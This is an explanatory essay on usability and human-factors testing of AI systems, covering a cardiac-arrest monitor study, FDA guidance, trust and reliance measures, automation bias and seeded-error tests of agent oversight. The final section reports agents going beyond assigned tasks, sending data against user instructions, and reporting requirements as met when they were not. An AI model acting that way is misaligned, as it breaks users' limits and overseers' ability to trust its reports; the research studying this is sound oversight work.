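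Researchers then look for the cause of every use error and every close call, in which the participant made a mistake but corrected it. A nurse who sets the wrong threshold may have misread a digit, pressed the wrong button or misunderstood which alarm "primary" refers to on the screen. The first mistake calls for larger type, the second for a different layout and the third for different words. Inattention is a poor explanation, since nurses in intensive care are often busy with something else and the design has to work for them anyway.

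### The cardiac-arrest monitor

Oh and colleagues ran their summative test with 22 intensive-care nurses in a room that resembled a nurses' station. Each nurse had 15 minutes of training and, ten minutes later, began a 20-minute session with 18 tasks. Finishing a task counted as a success even if the nurse had struggled or corrected a mistake. The target was a success rate of at least 70%, and the nurses reached 90% overall, but their success varied widely between tasks.

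| Task | Marked critical by the researchers? | Success rate | Cause of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds for the cardiac-arrest alarms | No | 45% | The button was hard to see |
| Review how a patient's score has changed | No | 55% | Nurses could not find the information |
| Check the history of heart-rhythm alarms | No | 68% | Nurses could not find the information |
| Check an alarm's severity and the breathing rate | Yes | 73% | The colours differed from those of a familiar system |
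| Check an alarm's severity and the heart rate | Yes | 91% | The colours differed from those of a familiar system |
| Silence an alarm after checking it | Yes | 100% | None |
| Read the current score (two tasks) | No | 100% | None |

The average looks good because most tasks were easy. The 22 nurses made 396 attempts and failed about 40 times, with 29 failures on the three tasks at the top of the table. When 18 tasks have equal weight, the average can be 94% even if every user fails the same one. A manufacturer who looked only at the average could sell a monitor on which most nurses cannot set the new alarm.

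Oh and colleagues did not classify setting the thresholds as critical, perhaps because the monitor's ordinary alarms for heart rate and blood pressure would still sound. However, a nurse who leaves a threshold too high may get no early warning, so the task seems to fit FDA's definition of a critical task, which includes tasks that merely could cause serious harm. The classification matters because manufacturers look hardest at failures on critical tasks.

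The pass mark can hide a fault too. Six of the 22 nurses failed the critical task of checking an alarm's severity and the patient's breathing rate, yet the task passed because the 73% success rate was above the target. The nurses failed because the colours had changed. A system they had used before showed the three levels of severity in red, yellow and cyan, while the new one used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow. The researchers expect training and experience to reduce these errors, which may be true for nurses who use only this monitor. Changing the colours would be safer, because a nurse who moves between wards would otherwise have to remember two colour codes and would be most likely to mix them up in an emergency.

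The nurses' opinions gave little sign of these problems. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5, and they rated the ability to change alarm limits 4.7 for usefulness, but a person can value a function without being able to operate it. The result from the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey, was less favorable at 67.3 out of 100, which counts as "OK", but a designer can't work out from such a score what to change.

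The test also omitted the most important situation for an AI device, a wrong prediction, which appeared in none of the 18 published tasks. The nurses twice had to read the score, and all of them could. This shows that the score is easy to find, but it is little evidence that nurses would use it safely. When every prediction is right, a nurse who trusts the score blindly does just as well as one who checks it against the patient's condition.

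A better test would include a patient whose score stays at 20 while the blood pressure falls, and a stable patient whose score jumps to 85 because a sensor has slipped. It should also include an outdated score. The software recalculates only every half hour, so a patient can get much worse after the last update, making a score that was reasonable at the time dangerous to rely on. The screen shows the score's age in minutes, and a test could show whether nurses take notice of it. In each case, the researchers would record whether the nurse examines the patient or calls a doctor, as others have done in experiments on how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation could not show the effect on patients' safety, and they recommend studies in working hospitals.

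### How many users are enough?

Suppose that a fault affects a share p of users. The chance that one user avoids it is 1 − p, and the chance that n users all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing the fault with 5 users | With 22 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | Over 99% | 9 |
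| 10% | 41% | 90% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 299 |

More than half of the nurses (55%) failed to use the hidden threshold button, so a formative test with five of them would have had a 98% chance of exposing the problem while the button was still easy to move. Small tests are more likely to miss rare faults. All 22 nurses silenced the alarm, but if 13% of all nurses were unable to, a group of 22 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The result is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 30%, but weak evidence against one of 5%.

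The formula assumes that each participant has the same chance of running into the fault and that one participant's experience does not affect another's. It also assumes that the tasks give the fault a chance to appear and that the observers recognise it when it does. Real tests often break the first assumption. If a fault affects nearly all beginners and hardly any experienced staff, the result depends on whom the team recruits. Half of the nurses in the Korean study had worked for more than ten years and only two for less than three, so the test could easily have missed a problem that mainly affects new nurses.

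Usability specialists have argued for decades about whether five users are enough. The 31% figure is an average across projects. Jakob Nielsen, one of the inventors of heuristic evaluation, popularized it along with the advice to test with about five people at a time. The main argument for small tests is that a team with money for 15 participants learns more from three rounds of five than from one round of 15, because it can fix the design between rounds and test the fixes.

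The main objection is that an average hides the faults that are hard to find. If half of a product's faults each affect 61% of users and the other half each affect 1%, the average is still 31%, but five users would reveal only about 52% of the faults, not 84%, and would miss nearly all the rare ones. Rare faults can also be severe, and if a million people use a device, a fatal mistake that 1% of them make is made by 10,000 people.

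Small groups are adequate for formative tests but not for summative ones. Even a large summative test can't rule out very rare errors, since a team would need 2,995 participants for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one user in a thousand. For such faults, manufacturers have to rely on the risk analysis, designs that make the error impossible, and reports from actual use.

Small usability tests are less likely to reveal mistakes that involve AI, because the AI has to be wrong and the user has to follow it in the same session. Suppose the monitor's score is badly wrong in 2% of readings and half of the nurses would follow a wrong score. A nurse who takes one reading then has a 1% chance of being misled, and a test with five nurses has only a 5% chance of revealing the problem. If the researchers deliberately show every nurse a wrong score, each nurse's chance of being misled rises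 to 50%, and the test has a 97% chance of revealing the problem. Planting the error doesn't show how often nurses will be misled in practice, but it lets researchers learn from a small test what nurses do when the AI is wrong.

### What FDA asks for

The FDA published draft recommendations on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and had not finalized them by early October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing them one of its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even final guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can choose another approach that satisfies the law.

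In the draft, FDA treats misunderstood information as a risk in its own right. A clinician who reads an AI system's output often can't check the reasoning behind it, and may not know that the system performs worse on some forms of a disease. The agency expects more errors when users have little training in interpreting the output, when they must act urgently, when the model's results have no evident biological explanation, and when updates change the model. The last three conditions clearly could apply to a nurse using a cardiac-arrest score, and the first may as well.

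Manufacturers whose devices involve critical tasks should carry out full human factors validation. For other devices, FDA suggests that manufacturers who rely on warnings or other information to control a risk should test whether users can find and apply that information. One suggested method is a small clinical study that records how users interpret the AI's output and what they then do. FDA adds that manufacturers may have to address any risk from misinterpretation, not only the risk of serious harm. By this standard, users must be able to read a score correctly and make a sound decision with it.

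The second document, on human factors information, became final in May 2026 and applies to submissions that FDA has received since 1 August. It helps manufacturers decide how much evidence to send. According to FDA, a short summary is enough for a modified device if its interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling all stay the same. If there are no critical tasks, if a change does not affect them, or if the interface is simple and has a long record of safe use, the manufacturer can leave out test results but should explain why in more detail. An example is a new blood lancet, a disposable blade for pricking the skin, that closely resembles those already on sale. Otherwise FDA expects a full report with a use-related risk analysis and a summative test, for example when the maker of an implanted drug pump replaces the doctor's monochrome control screen with a colour touchscreen and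 new icons.

These categories determine only what a manufacturer sends to FDA. At a public meeting in July 2026, FDA staff said that the same standard of testing applies whether or not the agency sees the results. Companies must also follow the separate quality regulation, which requires many of them to include usability in their design requirements. The staff said that manufacturers have the most discretion in deciding whether a device with critical tasks needs new test results in its submission. FDA has no fixed definition of a complex interface, partly because features such as AI keep changing what counts as complex.

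One of FDA's examples is less convincing for AI. In it, a company changes the algorithm in software that helps doctors find lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the screen unchanged. FDA would accept a statement that the change does not affect human factors, without a new user test. This saves effort when the change is small, and the agency can still examine the algorithm's accuracy separately. But people respond to how a system behaves as well as to how it looks. If the new version marks twice as many harmless spots, doctors may begin to ignore the marks. If it almost never misses a lesion, they may search less carefully themselves and overlook one that it does miss. A manufacturer should therefore check whether a change in the pattern of errors could alter what users do, even when the screen stays the same.

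The rules for chatbots and other generative systems are even less settled. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and evaluate them before release. The agency also plans to draft guidance on the subject in fiscal year 2027. Because a chatbot's replies vary, a team running a usability test must either fix them in advance or let them vary. Fixing the replies makes participants' results comparable but removes much of what happens in a real conversation. If the replies vary, as in trials of medical chatbots with the public, the team must recruit enough people for the less common replies to appear.

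## How is trust measured, and when does it point to a faulty design?

The nurses who tested the cardiac-arrest monitor gave high ratings to a function that many of them could not operate. Ratings of trust can mislead in the same way. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, which researchers have to observe. Trust and reliance can differ. A pharmacist may distrust the dosing software but follow it because the hospital requires it, and a patient may say they trust a symptom checker but call a doctor as soon as it recommends rest.

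Trust in an AI system helps only if the system deserves it, so more trust is not a goal in itself. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies, 16 of which used surveys. Features that raised trust included smiling virtual agents and deeper artificial voices, neither of which makes an answer more accurate.

Too little reliance is also a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors either failed to get the model's best answers or did not use them.

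Designers should aim for appropriate reliance, which means that people recognize whether the AI's advice is right or wrong and follow or reject it accordingly. A single trust score can't show whether a design achieves this, but comparing scores can help. If a team makes the AI less accurate without changing the interface, trust should fall. If it doesn't, the interface may be hiding the errors. If the team changes only the tone or appearance and trust rises, people trust the system more even though it is no more accurate.

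### What trust questionnaires measure

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which dates from 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express suspicion, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." The other seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity." Researchers reverse the ratings of the suspicious statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

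McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scale works for modern AI in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In each of two studies, 270 people read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In the first study, the system had served the user either well or badly. In the second, it had acted either fairly or unfairly, for example by listing sponsored plans first without telling the user. Trust was clearly higher for the better system every time. Average trust in a medical diagnosis app, for example, was 4.66 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had not.

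Twelve statements are too many to put to someone repeatedly during a task, so the researchers also developed a short version with three. One is "The AI assistant is reliable," and the other two express confidence and trust in it. In two more studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short version also distinguished good systems from bad ones. Both versions predicted whether people intended to follow the system's recommendations.

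These results show that people's answers change when they learn that a system is bad, but not that the answers predict behaviour, because nobody in the four studies used an AI system. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are an imperfect guide to actions. The link between trust and intention may also look stronger than it is, because people rated similar statements, "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation", within minutes of each other. The descriptions also stated what had gone wrong, whereas real users often have to notice an error for themselves.

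Another problem is that trust and distrust may not be opposites. McGrath and colleagues found that the suspicious and positive statements formed two separate groups, but could not rule out that people simply respond differently to negative wording. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites earlier studies with the same pattern and extends the testing to chatbots and automated vehicles that either worked well or failed.

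A team looking for manipulative design should report suspicion separately, because averaging it with trust can hide it. Suppose one user gives every statement a 4 and another gives every statement a 6, rating the product as both reliable and deceptive. After the scores for suspicion are reversed, their averages are 4.0 and 4.3, so a user with no strong opinion looks almost the same as one who has noticed something wrong. The team should also be careful with the short version, which contains none of the statements about suspicion.

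Asking people how skilled they are is no substitute for testing them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test scores, and found almost no correlation (0.055). All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure may not apply widely.

### Does trust follow performance?

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared people's trust ratings with an AI system's actual performance. Each of the 418 participants in the UK saw 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with the AI's estimate of melanoma risk, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the estimate. Some participants received more information about the system beforehand than others. A demonstration that blurring or rotating a picture could change the result was the only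 information that reliably affected how closely their ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. The match did not improve as participants saw more cases.

That is not surprising, because the researchers did not tell participants the correct diagnoses. People who use a skin app at home often don't know the correct diagnosis either. Participants also struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, so asking about both may add little.

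An interface can also make people less critical without changing their trust ratings. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture of a social situation, with an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind that verdict. They altered some of the reasoning by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail, and varied whether the text sounded hesitant, neutral or confident.

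Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none. A confident tone lowered the odds of reporting an error by nearly 40% compared with a neutral one, while trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed. A team that measured only trust would have concluded that the confident tone was harmless. The effect could differ in ordinary use, because the researchers asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which most products don't do.

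### Measuring what people do with advice

To measure reliance precisely, researchers ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and let them revise the answer. They can then calculate six measures:

- **Agreement:** the share of all final answers that match the advice.
- **Switching:** the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- **Over-reliance:** the share of wrong advice that people follow.
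- **Under-reliance:** the share of right advice that people reject.
- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person keeps the first answer.

Suppose hospital staff must decide whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, and the AI's advice is right for 80 of them. Before seeing the advice, the staff are right about 56 of the 80 X-rays the AI gets right and 16 of the 20 it gets wrong, for a total of 72. With interface A, they then follow 77 of the right suggestions and 18 of the wrong ones. With interface B, they follow 74 of the right suggestions and five of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice is right.

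| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95 of 100 (95%) | 79 of 100 (79%) |
| Final accuracy | 77 + 2 = 79% | 74 + 15 = 89% |
| Over-reliance | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Under-reliance | 3 of 80 (4%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Switching | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |

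Agreement and switching are both higher with A, although it leads to ten more wrong answers. Staff using A would do slightly better if they followed every suggestion without looking at the X-ray, since the AI is right 80% of the time. Staff using B do better than either they or the AI would alone. A product team that treated acceptance of suggestions as a sign of success would therefore choose A, the worse design.

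Accuracy alone can't show which design is better if some mistakes do more harm than others. Design B leads to 13 fewer cases of following wrong advice than design A, but three more cases of rejecting right advice. B is the better choice unless rejecting right advice does more than about four times as much harm (13 ÷ 3) as following wrong advice. The team should estimate those harms before the test, when it doesn't yet know which design the estimates will favor.

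Readers also have to check how a percentage was calculated. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists a formula for over-reliance that divides the number of times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one by the number of all initial disagreements. By that formula, over-reliance under A is 14 of 40 (35%), not 90%.

Asking for a first answer also changes the situation researchers want to measure. People who have already committed to an answer tend to rely less on wrong advice, which is why some designers build this step into products. If the real product shows its advice immediately, a test that asks for an answer first may make it look safer than it is. A team can account for this by showing a second group the advice immediately and comparing how often the two groups follow wrong suggestions.

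### What 22 studies of reliance found

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three views of what it means. In ten studies, researchers took what the review calls the traditional view, that people should follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. The weakness of this view is that people often agree with the AI without relying on it. For example, 56 of the 74 correct suggestions that staff followed under interface B only confirmed what they already thought.

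Another ten studies used the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the first answer and the advice differed in correctness, and uses the two relative measures in the table. The remaining two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse. The terms can be confusing because the dominance view classes giving up a wrong answer for right advice as "beneficial over-reliance", while the other views would treat it as appropriate.

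Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. The review classifies seven studies as showing a positive influence, five as negative and six as having no explicit effect. Second opinions and designs that made people think for themselves helped. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did several kinds of explanation. The negative influences included difficult tasks and poor first impressions, which are conditions designers must work around rather than failed attempts to improve reliance.

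These results are hard to apply to professional products because 20 of the 22 studies used novices, mostly paid online workers. Their tasks included judging hotel reviews and identifying birds, and in seven studies the AI was simulated. A doctor who follows bad advice may harm a patient, which is far more serious than misidentifying a bird. Doctors also know more about their task than novices do, so they may make different mistakes. The measures can still be used with professionals, but the size of an effect among online workers is a poor predictor of its size in a hospital.

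### When radiologists receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main set wrong.

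Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81% and 25%. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to about 46%.

Automation bias may not explain the whole fall. As the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder, the radiologists would have made more mistakes on them anyway. The same problem arises when researchers score single answers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiologists in training, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have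 made the same mistake alone.

Reading the same images with and without AI allows a fairer comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for dangerous bulges in blood vessels, both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only seven times with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers more here than in the mammogram experiment, but 30 ratings per group are too few to show that experts are safe from automation bias.

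Eye tracking can help explain what goes wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that used it. When the AI missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at the cancer less often and for less time. This suggests that a warning to "check the AI's result" would come too late if it appeared after the reader had moved on.

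None of these experiments shows that AI makes breast screening worse overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A hospital also has to count the cancers the AI finds that readers would have missed.

### Testing one feature at a time

Trust ratings can reveal a faulty design if only one feature changes and the AI's accuracy stays the same. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar used this approach in a study of conversational style, which McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective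 than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was highly conversational for some participants and less so for others.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Every answer in this study was wrong, so any increase in credibility was a change for the worse. In most studies, researchers can argue about how much trust a system deserves.

The researchers also varied how people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to verify the information, some had to click it before continuing, and others had neither. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. People who click voluntarily may be more sceptical to begin with, so the fairest test of an optional button is to compare everyone who was offered it with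 everyone who wasn't.

The experiment included no right answers, so it can't show whether the conversational style also makes people more willing to accept good advice. It also measured what people believed, not what they would do about their health. A product team could test both. The insurer from the earlier example could prepare right and wrong advice for its symptom checker and write each piece in a warm and a plain style, with the same medical content. It would assign people to a style at random and record whether they follow the advice, look for a second opinion or call the nurse.

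If the warm version leads people to follow more wrong advice and no more right advice, the team should drop it. If they follow more of both, the team has to weigh the benefits against the harm, as in the X-ray example. If the version helps people tell right advice from wrong, they will follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong.

Such a test needs more people than an ordinary usability test. Suppose 50% of users follow a wrong answer in the plain version and 60% in the warm one. If each person sees one wrong answer, the team needs nearly 400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The team must also correct the false information before participants leave.

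### Does friction help?

If a test shows over-reliance, the team can add friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes people slow down or do more of the thinking. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six forms of friction. The 24 participants wrote texts of 50 to 80 words with each of the six chatbots with friction, with an ordinary chatbot, and without AI. After each text, they rated on a five-point scale how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The average for the ordinary chatbot was 2.0.

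| Friction | Increase in sense of ownership | Notable effect |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 | Largest gain in memory of the text; annoyed people who wanted facts |
| The prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long | 1.92 | Largest increases in time and frustration |
| The chatbot gives one sentence at a time | 1.38 | About six prompts per text, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot |
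| The reply disappears after 15 seconds until the user unlocks it again | 1.21 | People lost the text before they had finished reading |
| The user must draft an answer before seeing the reply | 1.04 | Smallest increase in frustration, but no clear gain in memory |
| The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 | Kept both hands busy, so people could not scroll properly |

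All six versions also increased the workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot. People needed an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and having to write long prompts added 3.41 minutes. All six also took longer on average than writing without AI, so for such short texts, the added friction cancelled out the time the chatbot would have saved.

One participant met the word limit by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. Both did extra work without thinking more. A team that checked only the length of prompts would have counted this as success.

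The results for memory were more promising. When participants later tried to recall their texts, they scored 0.38 out of 1 for those written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for those written alone. Using the version that only asked questions raised the score by 0.40 compared with the ordinary chatbot. However, Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught errors, and someone may remember a false claim well because they worked hard to put it into their own words.

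To find out whether friction makes people safer, a team would have to include some false claims in the replies and count how many end up in the finished texts. It should also count the correct and useful facts that people leave out. One participant said of the version with the 15-second limit, "I just wrote it myself," which avoids the chatbot's mistakes but also gives up its help.

The best choice also depends on the task. Questions helped people who had not yet formed an opinion but frustrated those who already had one. Several participants wanted to be able to switch friction on and off. This would make it less annoying, but it would be off for anyone who didn't expect a mistake. A team could make friction compulsory only for decisions where an error would be serious, such as whether to take a new medicine, and optional elsewhere. For AI agents that carry out many steps, the team would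 also have to decide which steps are important enough to interrupt.

### Is calibrated trust the right target?

Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration is too narrow a goal for many real decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. The tool's answer was accurate and the hiker's trust was justified, but neither fact shows whether taking the shortest path was a sensible plan. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

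Calibration requires a known right answer. That is reasonable for a fracture on an X-ray, where the possible answers are clear and someone can establish the truth. It doesn't work for a family deciding whether an elderly parent should move into a care home, because they may not know all their options or agree on what matters most. The AI may also change what people want during the conversation. Benk and Sokol therefore suggest that AI should help people work out their goals and how to decide, as well as which option to choose.

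They consider the objection that better mathematics could solve the problem by defining the best decision from the probability and value of each outcome. They answer that people don't know these probabilities and values in such situations. They also concede that calibrated trust is useful for well-defined problems, and that it is difficult to judge how people decide. For example, few would call the hiker's decision a success after the injury, however carefully the hiker had made it.

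The objection is a good reason not to reduce every decision to accepting or rejecting advice, but open-ended decisions usually depend on some facts that a tester can check. Park and colleagues planted contradictions in reasoning about moral questions and could count how many people noticed them, even where the verdict was debatable. A tester could similarly have an AI assistant give the family a wrong figure for the care home's fees and see whether anyone questions it. The tester could also ask the family to list its options before and after the conversation. If help at home appears only on the first list, and the assistant never discussed it, the design may be narrowing the decision even if all the assistant's facts are correct.

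## How can a test show whether people will catch an AI agent's errors?

A wrong figure in a conversation about care-home fees does no harm until someone acts on it, but an AI agent can act on its own mistakes. Many agents ask users to approve some actions beforehand or review the finished work, and their makers rely on those users to catch mistakes. Before release, a team can run a seeded-error test to check whether users do catch them.

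The team starts by choosing which kinds of error to test, because people may be good at catching one kind and bad at another. An agent can do something nobody asked for, break a limit the user has set, get a fact wrong or leave out part of the task. The test also needs plenty of correct work, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The team then gives each group of people a different display and records the share of errors they catch, the share of correct actions they reject (false alarms), the time they take and how confident they are. Confidence is most informative when people are wrong, because someone who misses an error but feels certain won't look again later, as an unsure person might.

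### What an approval prompt has to show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four displays and decided whether to approve each of 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

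| What the display showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

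Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display only connected facts already in the log, showing that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. People using it approved ten fewer bad requests out of 120 than people using the log. With only 20 people per display, this difference could be due to chance. Its plausible range runs from 20 percentage points fewer approvals to 4 points more. When an error depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 bad requests with each display.

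In ordinary use, far fewer than half of an agent's requests are bad. Suppose ten in 1,000 are. At the rates in the table, a person with the best display would stop about eight of them, refuse about 140 good requests and spend more than nine hours deciding. With the shortest prompt, the same person would stop four or five, refuse about 80 good requests and need half the time. Few people would keep up either routine, and as they sped up they would probably catch fewer bad requests. A team should therefore repeat the test with only a small share of bad requests.

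Participants must also consider a planted error to be an error. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it read their bank transactions. Many of the 30 may have welcomed the call. A team can distinguish missed errors from welcome actions by asking participants afterwards which actions they wanted.

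### Reviewing work the agent has finished

Many people would rather leave an agent alone and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its standard display describes each step in text, with summaries and screenshots.

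In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in whenever they liked. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The hardest task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The display did contain the information, but in long, repetitive text that participants found tiring to read.

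The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants noticed that the agent's answer was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs, and people took longest with the checklist. Participants' explanations are more useful than the percentages because they show why people missed errors. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked sensible, including one who wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart shows mainly the plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

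For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the standard display and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages the researchers published.

| Result | Standard display | New display |
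|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | None of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people found each error about 40 seconds faster, but they found no more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, only because there were two fewer false alarms. People who missed an error were also more confident than before. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain, and the time difference could easily be chance. Still, a company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have launched the new display as a safety improvement.

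The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers ticked every requirement that the agent reported as met, even when the agent had not met it. A team could test this by removing the ticks and keeping the links. Participants could also search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life.

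### Errors that give no sign of themselves

People may check more carefully when something looks wrong. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several had stopped checking its output and realised this only afterwards. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the automatic checks did not detect in two, and visibly failed those checks in the other two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They readily dealt with the visible failures, which they had to fix before moving on, but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

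In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error. A programmer had to think of a case such as a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund, and notice that the balance was not zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where participants' checking failed. Participants went beyond running the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. They examined a relevant risk in 40 tasks, produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised what that evidence meant in 30, and repaired the code in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. A log that recorded only whether people had "reviewed" the code would have counted all 65 tasks as successes, a rate of 92%.

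Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying missed defects, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks they got right (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably indicated careful checking.

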